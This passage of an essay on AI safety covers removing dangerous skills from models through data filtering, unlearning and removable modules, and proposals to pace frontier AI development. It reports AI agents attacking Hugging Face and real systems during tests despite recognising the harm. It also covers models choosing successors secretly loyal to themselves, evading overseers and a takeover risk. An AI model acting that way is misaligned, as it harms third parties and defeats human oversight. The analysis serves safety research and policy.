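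Power could become concentrated much faster than that. A leader who wants to seize control today needs the help of many people, some of whom may refuse. Amodei describes powerful AI as millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, working 10 to 100 times as fast as people. A company or government with sole control of such a workforce would need far fewer human helpers. No public incident comes close to this, so the argument for this danger is still almost entirely theoretical.

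Economic disruption, which Amodei also counts among the serious risks of AI, should be easier to observe because governments keep regular statistics on jobs. An early sign might be companies hiring fewer white-collar workers.

Companies may hire less because of AI, but they also hire less when higher interest rates make expansion more expensive or when they have recently taken on too many people. The evidence that AI was responsible would be stronger if hiring fell most in the jobs that AI does best, and fell further as the models improved.

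Even if AI caused the whole fall, that would be evidence of economic harm, not of society losing its ability to respond. Widespread job losses might make voters more willing to restrain AI. A more direct sign of disempowerment would be a government that wanted to restrict AI but could not afford to. This danger probably comes with the longest warning of the three, but the warning is ambiguous because every change has other possible causes, and there may be no single moment when it is clear that people should act.

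### Which danger closes the window first

For hacking, misalignment may become catastrophic before misuse does. Developers run each new model first, often with its safeguards turned off for testing, while most criminals have to wait for a release or for an open-weight model to catch up. If Amodei's dates are right and open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, outsiders would get a model able to build such a botnet between about July 2027 and April 2028. The delay could be longer, because AISI measured the gap from released models, and companies test models before releasing them.

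This order is very uncertain. Criminals might do more damage with a weaker model than OpenAI's agents did, because criminals intend harm, whereas the agents caused it while pursuing a score. Someone could also steal a new model before its release. The public evidence on biology is too thin to support any order.

If misuse comes first, a developer can withhold a model from the public and still use it for alignment research. Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the risk of misuse, and its staff heavily use Model 2, which the company has no plans to release. In this case, public release is too dangerous, but the window stays open inside the company as long as nobody steals the model. Independent researchers can no longer study the best models or use them in their own work.

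If misalignment comes first, keeping the model inside the company does not solve the problem, because the model is dangerous there. After the July attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, on its latest models intended for release. It moved staff to security and alignment, and at the end of August its largest planned training run was still on hold. Alignment researchers could continue with smaller experiments and use older models that they understood better. But they would have to do without the most capable models as researchers, which plans for automated alignment research depend on.

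Structural disruption would call for different measures, such as limits on who may control powerful AI and ways to share the income it produces. These measures can conflict with the response to misuse. Keeping the strongest models inside a few companies protects the public from criminals, but it gives those companies a growing advantage over everyone else, including the governments that are supposed to oversee them.

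## Training experiments that keep research skill and remove dangerous skills

Developers might be able to widen the window by shaping a model's capability profile, so that it is good at alignment research but bad at making weapons or breaking into computers. How much time this gains depends on how many dangers they can remove, because the window closes as soon as one of them becomes unmanageable:

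U = min(U_biology, U_hacking, U_misalignment, …)

Each term on the right is the window's upper edge if we consider only one danger. If biological misuse would close the window in 12 months and hacking would close it in 15, a perfect method for removing biological knowledge would extend the window by only three months.

A developer can remove a dangerous skill from a model or withhold it, which means blocking users from reaching a skill the model still has. Only removal helps if someone steals the model or if the danger comes from the model itself.

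### Filtering the training text

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict a huge collection of text. The simplest way to keep it ignorant of a subject is to remove that subject from the text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) did this for biology that could help someone make a weapon.

The researchers searched every document for terms from a list of dangerous topics. If a document contained at least two, a small AI classifier decided whether to drop it. The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document, 8 to 9% of the total. The two-stage filter used less than 1% as much computing power as training. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on filtered or unfiltered text.

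The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about dangerous biology when they could not compare the answer options. Their scores on subjects other than biology did not noticeably fall. They also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens about the missing subject, over ten times as much as safeguards added after training could withstand. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this training takes little computing power, but think good text on truly dangerous topics would be hard to get. The fairly harmless substitute text they used, together with its test questions, cost over $200,000 to make.

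Filtered models still did well on questions about dangerous material when given a passage containing the answer, so a model that can search the web may be able to find and use information that was removed from its training data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could make use of this by connecting the model to a library of sensitive material that only trusted users can access.

Anthropic found a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the model's score on multiple-choice questions about them fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing:

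(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

The model did not get significantly worse at anything else they tested. They did not study how well the removal held up under further training. They also had trouble recognising dangerous text. When they added a second check, using the classifier that had done best on artificial examples, filtering no longer reduced the model's dangerous knowledge.

Dropping whole documents is also wasteful, since an article about farming may contain only two sentences about a disease. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a safe stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve biology, which is closely related. A classifier marked the medical tokens, and the model either did not learn from them or saw a blank in their place. Rathi and Radford measured the effect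 as a slowdown:

slowdown = C_filtered / C_unfiltered

C_filtered is the compute used to train the filtered model, and C_unfiltered is the compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well. For the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, blanking out tokens produced a slowdown of over 7,000, while dropping documents produced one of about 30. The model scored close to chance on two medical exams. It became slightly worse at biology, but no worse at other sciences or the humanities.

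The slowdown grew with model size, which is encouraging because frontier models are far larger. But Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, since a capable enough model might learn a lot from the few passages a filter misses.

Outsiders cannot tell how much of this companies already do. OpenAI said it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the training data for its 2025 open-weight model. But Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about their training data.

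### Making a trained model forget

Filtering requires a developer to decide what to remove before an expensive training run. Unlearning is cheaper because it starts from a finished model. In RMU, a leading method, the developer trains the model a little more so that its internal activity becomes random when it processes text about the unwanted subject and stays the same for other text.

Knowledge removed by methods like RMU comes back easily. Rathi and Radford's largest model needed 13 times as much text to relearn medicine after token filtering as after RMU. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, a method similar to RMU, and found that it quickly stopped working even when they trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. A developer could therefore restore a dangerous skill by accident while improving a model for some other purpose.

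Most unlearning research also concerns facts rather than abilities, according to *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026). That paper traced some abilities to particular attention heads, the components that relate parts of a text to one another, and removed the abilities by switching those heads off. The experiments were meant to locate the abilities rather than remove them permanently.

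### Confining knowledge to a removable part

A developer can also decide in advance where in the network a subject will go. Cloud and colleagues proposed this in 2024 under the name gradient routing, and Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method. It works like this:

1. Reserve a small part of the network for the unwanted subject.
2. When the model trains on text labelled as that subject, change only the reserved part.
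3. When it trains on text labelled as harmless, switch the reserved part off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it.
4. When the label is uncertain, train the whole network as usual.
5. After training, set the reserved part to zero.

The main advantage over filtering is that this method works with less accurate labels. If a classifier misses a passage about the unwanted subject, training on that passage still mostly changes the reserved part of the model, where related knowledge is already stored.

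Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and removed biology knowledge from it. At equal performance on other subjects, it did worse on biology than models trained on filtered text. The method slowed training on general knowledge by 6%. Restoring the biology knowledge took 92 million tokens of training, compared with 13 million after the unlearning method RMU and 85 to 92 million after filtering.

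Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a later version that Anthropic built with the research firm AE Studio. It adds separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Each module can be on or off, so one training run produces 2⁴ = 16 models. At seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, switching a module off worked about as well as filtering the subject out of the training data. The knowledge was also about as hard to restore as after filtering, and general performance did not suffer.

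Modules would suit automated alignment research well because a company could switch virology off for all its research agents and switch cybersecurity on only for the few that need it. But Anthropic has not used the method in any Claude model, and the experiments measured how well models predict text, not what they can do. A model that is bad at predicting text about hacking might still find a flaw in a program by reasoning about the code.

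### Withholding skills from users

In June 2026 Anthropic released the same model to the public as Claude Fable 5 and, with some safeguards lifted, to vetted organisations as Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic explained at the launch that classifiers check requests to Fable 5. If a request concerns hacking, biology or chemistry, or looks like an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a rival model, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

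The classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive hacking tasks in tests where no one tried to get around them. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a general way past the safeguards and did not find one, although AISI made progress towards one in a brief test.

The safeguards hinder legitimate users. Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions at launch, knowing many would be harmless, because it thought misuse could be catastrophic. A later Anthropic help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, still advises against using the model for professional biology research.

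Vetted access reduces this drawback. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, by November the company was offering the newest version to organisations that pass its checks. Like Project Glasswing, this access also gives software defenders a head start on attackers.

But the dangerous skills are still in the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models acknowledges that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of accessing the biology skills without the safeguards, for instance by stealing the model. The classifiers also do little to address misalignment inside the company, where staff use models without them. Mythos 5 was one of the models that attacked real systems during Anthropic's tests.

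Another of Fable 5's safeguards limits help with building frontier models. Anthropic says it is meant to avoid speeding up other developers who might lack adequate safeguards. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* reported that the original version made the model less effective at such requests without telling the user. Critics worried that this would obstruct academic research, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" (Fortune, 2026) and now tells users when the safeguard sends their request to a weaker model.

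Of these cases, this safeguard comes closest to favouring alignment research over capability research. It covers a narrow set of tasks, such as designing AI chips and building the systems that train a model across many computers. Alignment researchers who experiment on small models seldom need help with either. But the safeguard restricts Anthropic's customers, and the company can still use its own models for the same work. A company that wanted to slow itself down would need an internal rule, such as a delay before new models may be used for capability research.

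### Shaping motives through pretraining

A developer can leave a model's skills intact and try to make it less inclined to misuse them. Developers usually do this after pretraining, by rewarding good behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether the stories about AI in a model's pretraining data also affect this inclination.

The researchers trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. One was trained on ordinary text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The researchers then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions, such as designing a successor loyal to its developers or one secretly loyal to the model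 itself. They wrote the artificial documents to match only some of the scenarios, so that they could test whether any effect carried over to the rest.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, matching scenarios | Misaligned choices, separate scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra examples of bad AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra examples of good AI | 9% | 6% |

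The difference lasted through the usual later training. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model that had read ordinary text. The added documents lowered average performance on seven tests of general ability by at most four percentage points. Adding them only in the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit, so a developer would not have to restart pretraining.

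Adding examples of AI behaving well worked much better than removing discussion of AI. The best model was still trained on all the ordinary material about misbehaving AI, which is useful because automated alignment research needs models with knowledge of how AI systems go wrong. After later training, even the model given extra examples of misbehaving AI behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text, possibly because a pronounced tendency is easier to correct.

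These results fit O'Brien and colleagues' suggestion that filtering works well against precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not against general tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without any specific knowledge.

Tice and colleagues provide weak evidence about motives, however, because their models only chose between written descriptions of actions. Many of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that the attack was unethical and joined in anyway. A model that picks the right answer on a questionnaire may also act against that answer when it has a task to finish.

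### An AI that explains but does not act

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" designed to have no goals. One part would produce theories that could explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions by stating how likely something is to be true.

The system would also take account of every plausible theory instead of relying on its favourite. To judge whether an action is harmful, it would calculate

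P(harm | action) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(harm | theory, action).

Bengio and colleagues suggest a guardrail that would block an AI agent's action whenever the estimated risk of harm was above a set limit. The estimate would take into account several theories, each weighted by its probability of being right. Suppose one theory has a 90% chance of being right and implies that an action is harmless, while another has a 10% chance and implies a 50% risk of harm. The overall risk is 5%, but a system that trusted only the more likely theory would estimate it at zero.

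A Scientist AI could also propose hypotheses and experiments for alignment research. It would be most useful for conceptual work and for checking other systems' results, where today's agents are weak. If the design worked, it would remove much of the danger of misalignment, because the system would have no aims to pursue. The design would not by itself prevent misuse, since a person could still ask the system about weapons.

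Research involves a lot of action, such as writing code, running experiments, noticing when they fail and trying something else. If people do all of that, the research moves at human speed and much of the benefit of automation disappears. If agents do it, the developer needs safe agents, or at least a guardrail that rarely makes mistakes. Someone could also easily turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and then carrying out the answer. The paper presents a research plan rather than a working system, so it cannot show how much research ability would remain without agency.

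### What alignment research has in common with dangerous work

An automated alignment researcher has little use for virology, so a developer can remove that knowledge with almost no harm to the research. But the model needs to write code, design experiments and understand how models fail. Coding and experiment design also help with hacking and with building more capable AI, and understanding how models fail could help the model evade its overseers.

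Knowledge of how models fail is the most awkward kind to remove. Chen, Tucker and colleagues suggest filtering out papers that describe how an AI could scheme, sabotage work or cheat on its training, which might leave models less able and less inclined to do these things. Rathi and Radford mention removing material about tests that give models fake opportunities to misbehave and about monitoring models' reasoning. But designing such tests and monitors is a large part of what developers want automated researchers to do.

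Supporters of capability shaping can reply that one model does not have to do everything. A company could remove the literature on monitoring from the training data of most of its models and keep it for a few, which it would watch more closely. It could even remove this literature from the training data of the agents that do the research, and give them the relevant papers for each task. Filtered models can still use text they are given, which makes filtering less effective against misuse but would be an advantage here. The company would also have a record of what each agent had read. Rathi and Radford add that a capable model without the knowledge would have to reason at length to compensate, which gives monitors more reasoning to inspect.

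Training also doesn't have to separate research skill from dangerous skills perfectly. Much of the skill needed to break into well-defended networks is specialised, and an agent comparing two ways of training a small model never uses it. If removing that knowledge delayed dangerous hacking by six months, and no other danger arrived sooner, the window would last six months longer. Six months is close to the low end of Greenblatt's estimate of how long the whole useful period might last.

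The best argument against this is that dangerous skills may come from general ability rather than from any particular text. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Mythos 5 beat specialized protein models, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained it for the task. This shows that a developer can't prevent a dangerous skill just by not explicitly training for it. It doesn't show that a model with no biology could do the same, since Mythos 5 had presumably read plenty of ordinary biology.

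Hacking is probably harder to separate from research skill than biology is. Security flaws are often programming mistakes, which a good programmer has to be able to find. Attack and research skills overlap even more in cryptography. Developers also train models to program by trial and error, and filtering pretraining text does not remove what the models learn that way. A company can leave hacking exercises out of this training, but not debugging. Anthropic accepts that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

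The experiments so far cannot settle this, because they mostly removed knowledge of a subject from fairly small models and then checked whether general performance held up. None removed hacking skill and then checked whether the model could still do alignment research. AE Studio and Anthropic could come close to settling it by training a larger model with a cybersecurity module, switching the module off, and giving the model a simulated network to attack and problems like the ten alignment failures from the August experiment. If the model failed to attack the network but did well on the alignment problems, developers would have good reason to think they could widen the window this way.

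Even then, removing dangerous skills would protect against misuse only if other developers did it too, since criminals can switch to another company's model. A developer acting alone would get more protection against misalignment, because that risk comes from its own research agents. But those agents' dangerous skills are also the hardest to remove, because they are largely the skills the agents need to do their jobs.

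## Proposals to hold AI capability inside the window

Removing dangerous skills from models would raise the window's upper edge. Developers can also lengthen the window by slowing down, which reduces r, the rate of progress in the formula T = (U − L) / (r − u). The window lengthens more than proportionally if countermeasures keep improving at their old rate, u. Suppose the gap between the edges is worth 12 months of progress at the current rate, and countermeasures raise the upper edge a quarter as fast as capability rises. The window then lasts 16 months. Halving the rate of progress triples that to 48 months.

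### When to slow down

Companies and governments will probably tolerate only a limited amount of delay, and Carlsmith would save most of it for the window. In his September essay, Amodei makes a similar argument about the pause some people called for in 2023. He thinks it "made little sense" because the models of the time could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any serious extent, so researchers would have had little to study. He compares studying those models to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Researchers learn a great deal from current models about how AI goes wrong, and he believes an extra year or two with them could greatly reduce the risk.

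He has a good point about experiments, but some of the necessary work didn't require a capable model. In 2023, people could have started securing model weights, training auditors and designing ways to verify an agreement. Anthropic is now holding back a training run partly to secure its weights.

An early slowdown could also build habits and institutions for a later one, as Carlsmith grants. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* adds that a plan to wait for the automated coder, the AI that makes human software engineers dispensable, could fail if the government changes its mind, or if AI has passed more dangerous milestones by the time people agree that it has reached this one. The second worry is realistic, since almost nobody forecast the acceleration of 2026. Promises to slow down later are also doubtful because, as AI becomes more valuable, each company has more revenue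 to lose by stopping.

The group acknowledges that starting early delays the automated coder by more than it lengthens the takeoff afterwards, so much of the extra time comes while AI is less useful. In summer 2026, the group agreed on starting a moderate trial immediately and pacing aggressively by the time of the automated coder, but was divided over whether to pace aggressively at once. By 1 December its position had hardened. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wrote that the best course was to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal.

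The dispute about timing had therefore narrowed by the end of 2026. Amodei and Lifland both think the time to slow down has come, but they disagree about how much to slow down.

### What the proposals ask for

In the *Pacing the Frontier* letter of July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing AI development. The letter did not ask for a slowdown itself. More than 1,100 people signed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to The AI Daily Brief. Carlsmith calls this kind of preparation "building the brakes". Such preparation is easier to support than a pause, because people who disagree about whether to slow down can still agree that they may need to.

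The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September, doesn't limit capability. "Super intelligence" is the term Trump has told federal agencies to use for artificial intelligence. The accord calls for controls on the models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Companies take part voluntarily, though Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the accord leaves room for federal legislation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That is a fair description, but independent auditors would be useful for enforcing a real slowdown later.

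OpenAI went further on 30 November, when Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web reported that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already suggested a version that each company could adopt on its own. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes this version as a promise not to cross a limit until the company has reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Perplexity would be one of the measures used.

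Amodei's proposals have become stricter over the year. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed giving government the power to block or deter the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. In September, he called for evaluators with employee-like access inside every frontier company, and for coordination first among companies in democracies and then with authoritarian states. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned this into five principles for US law: risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier itself. Under these principles, the government could block training and internal use as well as public release. This change is important because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

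The AI Futures Project offers the US government four options:

1. Order a temporary pause, for instance by requiring companies to spend all their computing power on serving customers.
2. Set minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research, which leaves little for capability research.
3. Allow only models that finished training at least nine months ago to help with AI research.
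4. Cap the risk that each company may impose on the world, as estimated by independent assessors.

The group regards the risk cap as the best option in principle because it rewards companies for being safe instead of merely slow. Its example shows how far this would be from ordinary safety regulation. Taking off at full speed carries a 75% risk of an irreversible AI takeover, and the cap reduces that to about 40%. With three companies, each could then impose a risk of about 1% a month, which adds up to 40% in 17 months:

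1 − 0.99^(3 × 17) ≈ 0.40.

US aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure once in a billion flight hours.

A risk cap also relies on the judgement of assessors. Companies would lobby them, and a government could use them against a company it disliked. Amodei's proposal to block models whose safety has not kept up has the same weakness, and so do OpenAI's limits. Lifland therefore prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, which auditors can measure.

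Two plans would bring a much longer delay. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* describes an international agreement that would put off superintelligence until about 2040 and make all AI research public. Researchers at MIRI drafted a treaty in 2025 under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. The ban would last until people could develop superintelligence without risking catastrophe. MIRI's plan relies least on the window, because it is meant to stop AI from getting near the upper edge.

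| Proposal | When it takes effect | Who enforces it | Use of the time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* letter | No date or threshold | Governments | Depends on the later agreement |
| White House Accord | On signing | Companies and auditors | Gains no time |
| OpenAI's limits | When a model reaches a limit | Companies | Better understanding and monitoring of models |
| Amodei's principles for law | With each much more capable model | A US agency | Alignment, safeguards and public debate |
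| AI Futures Project's US options | By the automated coder at the latest | US government and auditors | Safety research, security and talks with China |
| *AI 2040* and MIRI's treaty | When states sign | The US, China and other states | Learning whether and how to build superintelligence safely |

### Anthropic's waiting period and delay

On 30 November Amodei announced two steps that Anthropic was taking on its own. One is to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Anthropic calls this an experiment and may lengthen the wait. Amodei suggests that legislation start with a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an expert agency could increase substantially.

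Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. The company will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the delay helped Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

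The waiting period's advantage over a general slowdown is that it applies only to capability research, so alignment researchers can use a new model from the first day. If AI would otherwise speed up both kinds of research equally, the wait favours alignment research.

The growth model from the discussion of takeoff gives a rough idea of how much time a wait gains. Suppose AI does all the research and both λ and r are 1, so that progress is proportional to the quality of the AI doing the work. Let D be the time software takes to double without a wait, τ the length of the wait, and D′ the doubling time with it. Researchers always use a model that is τ days old, so

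D′ = D × 2^(τ/D′).

If software would double every 30 days and the wait is 60 days, the doubling time becomes 60 days. The model in use is then half as good as the newest one, and research goes half as fast. For a window of four doublings, the total length in days is:

| Doubling time without a wait | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait | 9-month wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 120 | 154 | 240 | 287 | 514 |
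| 90 days | 360 | 397 | 502 | 562 | 860 |

A 14-day wait adds about five weeks in either case. A 60-day wait doubles the length of the faster takeoff but adds only about 40% to the slower one. The AI Futures Project likes waiting periods partly because they have little effect if recursive self-improvement turns out to be weak, so even sceptics might accept them. They also delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or align its successor to itself.

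More detailed models give similar results. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Lifland estimated that 14-day waits throughout takeoff would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Waits of 60 to 90 days would delay them by about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of takeoff, so they are not independent. Lifland's figures are also medians of very wide ranges.

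All of these delays fall short of the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. In the simple model, only the nine-month wait adds more than a year.

The six-week delay to pretraining matters even less to the pace of progress. In Lifland's model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay and apply them to the next model when training starts. The main benefit of the delay is probably the extra security and alignment work.

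### Whether Anthropic should do more alone

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Anthropic's offer is almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that Anthropic will lose control of its AI after six more generations of models. Six waits of 14 days would then gain humanity only 84 days. He calls this estimate generous because it assumes that nothing else advances while Anthropic waits. The takeoff models do give a smaller figure. He also objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait without a guarantee that competitors will do the same. He argues that a company that may be on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do.

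The best reply comes from Roger Dearnaley, in a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Suppose Anthropic believes that superintelligence has about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly, and about 60% if someone else does. Stopping alone would then make a good outcome less likely. It would be worthwhile only if it had a large enough chance of persuading others to stop. If a general slowdown raised the chance of a good outcome to 90%, the break-even probability p would satisfy

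0.9p + 0.6(1 − p) = 0.8,

so p would have to exceed two-thirds.

Häggström can answer that every company may believe it is the safest. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind make the same calculation about themselves, they and Anthropic all keep going. The argument also compares only stopping and racing, though Anthropic could adopt a 60-day wait by itself. But Gould and Bostock estimate that this would set Anthropic back about four months by the time of superintelligence, and Amodei says leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A 14-day wait would set it back about one month, which Anthropic could more easily accept.

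That is a reasonable explanation for Anthropic's choice of 14 days, but it also shows the limits of acting alone. A company that wants to stay ahead can slow down only as much as its lead allows, however great the danger. Carlsmith calls slowing down in this way "burning a lead", and distinguishes it from dropping out of the race, where a company accepts that it will fall behind.

Amodei wants to stay near the front because he hopes to start a "race to the top", in which other companies copy Anthropic's safety practices to compete for staff and customers. He concedes that this works to some extent from second place. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this is a reason not to lead, because leading also encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence.

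Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the six-week delay was real. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend those weeks on later stages of training anyway, and the public can't tell whether it did. Someone else thought a whistleblower would expose a fake delay, and the evaluators now working inside Anthropic might be able to check.

### Rivals abroad

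Amodei rejects a full stop mainly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Trump had the same worry about a much milder measure, an order on voluntary reviews of new models. He cancelled its signing in May 2026 because he feared it would "get in the way of that lead" over China (Fortune, 2026). He later signed a revised version.

The United States could slow down for some time without losing its lead over China. The AI Futures Project estimates that the US is four to eight months ahead in raw capability, but that China would take about a year to catch up if US companies stopped. Chinese developers would slow down too, because they train their models partly on the outputs of American ones and borrow American algorithms. A US slowdown might even lengthen the lead. US companies also cannot yet protect their models from theft by a determined state, so if one races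 to build superhuman AI before fixing this, China may get it too.

If the lead is worth about a year, whether that is enough depends on how much alignment work people need to do. Amodei seems to think careful development in democracies could make the risk very small. Lifland thinks reducing the risk that far would take many years, even with AI doing much of the research, so he considers an agreement with China necessary. If talks fail and China seems determined to race, he thinks the United States should resume development as slowly as it can without losing.

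People often describe the competition as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Carlsmith gives an example in which this is false. If your country builds superintelligence first, there is a 50% chance of extinction. If your rival does, the chance is 60%. If both go slowly, it is 10%. Give a surviving world led by your own country a value of 1, one led by your rival a value of v, and extinction a value of 0, and suppose that going slowly leads to something halfway between the first two. When your rival holds back, you should hold back as well if

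0.9 × (1 + v)/2 > 0.5,

which is true whenever v is above about 0.11. You would have to consider your rival's world nearly worthless to prefer racing. If your rival races, however, you have good reason to race too. Each side therefore needs to be able to trust the other, and a country that loudly assumes its rival will cheat may bring that about.

This reasoning fails if one government doesn't believe in the danger, because that government will race anyway. Amodei wants to hold China back in the meantime with export controls on chips, and supports three bills to tighten US policy. He also welcomed the hotline for AI incidents that the US and China agreed to in September, though the joint guidelines that IFP recommends would go further. China may also doubt American motives. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) treats Anthropic's June report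 on recursive self-improvement as a call for a slowdown, and notes that the company had reportedly filed to go public days before the report.

### Checking that companies comply

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes how auditors could check a waiting period. The developer computes a hash of the model's weights, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters them, and files it with an auditor. Until the wait is over, the developer may use that version only for safety testing. The wait could start at 10 days and rise to 90 as models develop problems that take longer to find, such as problems in how large groups of agents behave.

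The developer could keep training the model during the wait. The proposal allows this because a rule that also stopped training would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. An auditor could permit early use in an emergency, for example if a developer needed a corrected model to stop a harmful one.

A fingerprint proves which model the developer registered, but not what its staff do with it. Auditors would have to look at the model's activity and decide whether it counted as capability research. Anthropic's rule exempts alignment research, so auditors would also have to distinguish that from capability research, and the same coding agent may do both in an afternoon. The AI Futures Project would prefer exemptions for safety research and monitoring, but would drop them if companies abused them.

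Checking another country's compliance is harder than checking a company's. A state could physically interfere with monitoring equipment or hide a data centre, so the AI Futures Project wants verification hardware ready before anyone needs it. Without preparation, governments might have to switch off most of their AI chips temporarily to convince each other that they had stopped.

### Legal authority

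The AI Futures Project believes the US government could already order companies to slow down with almost no preparation. Some of the project's proposals may need approval from Congress, as may a government agency with the power to compel audits. Companies can limit themselves, but Amodei warned in September that some useful ways of coordinating are legally difficult without government support. OpenAI's idea of common limits that each company adopts on its own may therefore be easier to carry out, though a company could also abandon them without the others' agreement.

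States might act before Congress does. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum standard that most state laws could exceed, and he would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they followed the rules. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that pressure for new restrictions was building in Washington at the end of November. Even a sympathetic Congress may take longer to pass a law than AI takes to move through the window.

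### Progress without new training runs

A rule that limits only the largest training runs would miss much of the progress in AI. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, pointed out that regulation in several countries assumed developers would make models more capable mainly by scaling up pretraining. By then, companies were also making gains with reasoning models. Kaplan warns that a limit based on pretraining alone doesn't account for the skills models gain from later reinforcement learning. Even with fixed weights, a model can do more when developers give it better tools or run more copies of it.

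The AI Futures Project's strictest option, a complete pause on capability research, also has gaps. Companies could generate training data before the pause and store it, and engineers could keep making existing models cheaper to run. A rule about which models may do AI research covers more of this progress because it slows both the search for new methods and their use in training. People could still make discoveries without AI's help, but only at human speed.

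A long slowdown also risks a compute overhang, which could make takeoff very fast if an international agreement collapsed. *AI 2040* deals with this through "mutually assured compute destruction", which would let each side destroy the other's AI chips if the agreement broke down. A short domestic slowdown carries less of this risk because fewer unused chips and ideas build up in a few months.

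## Measures for setting a capability limit

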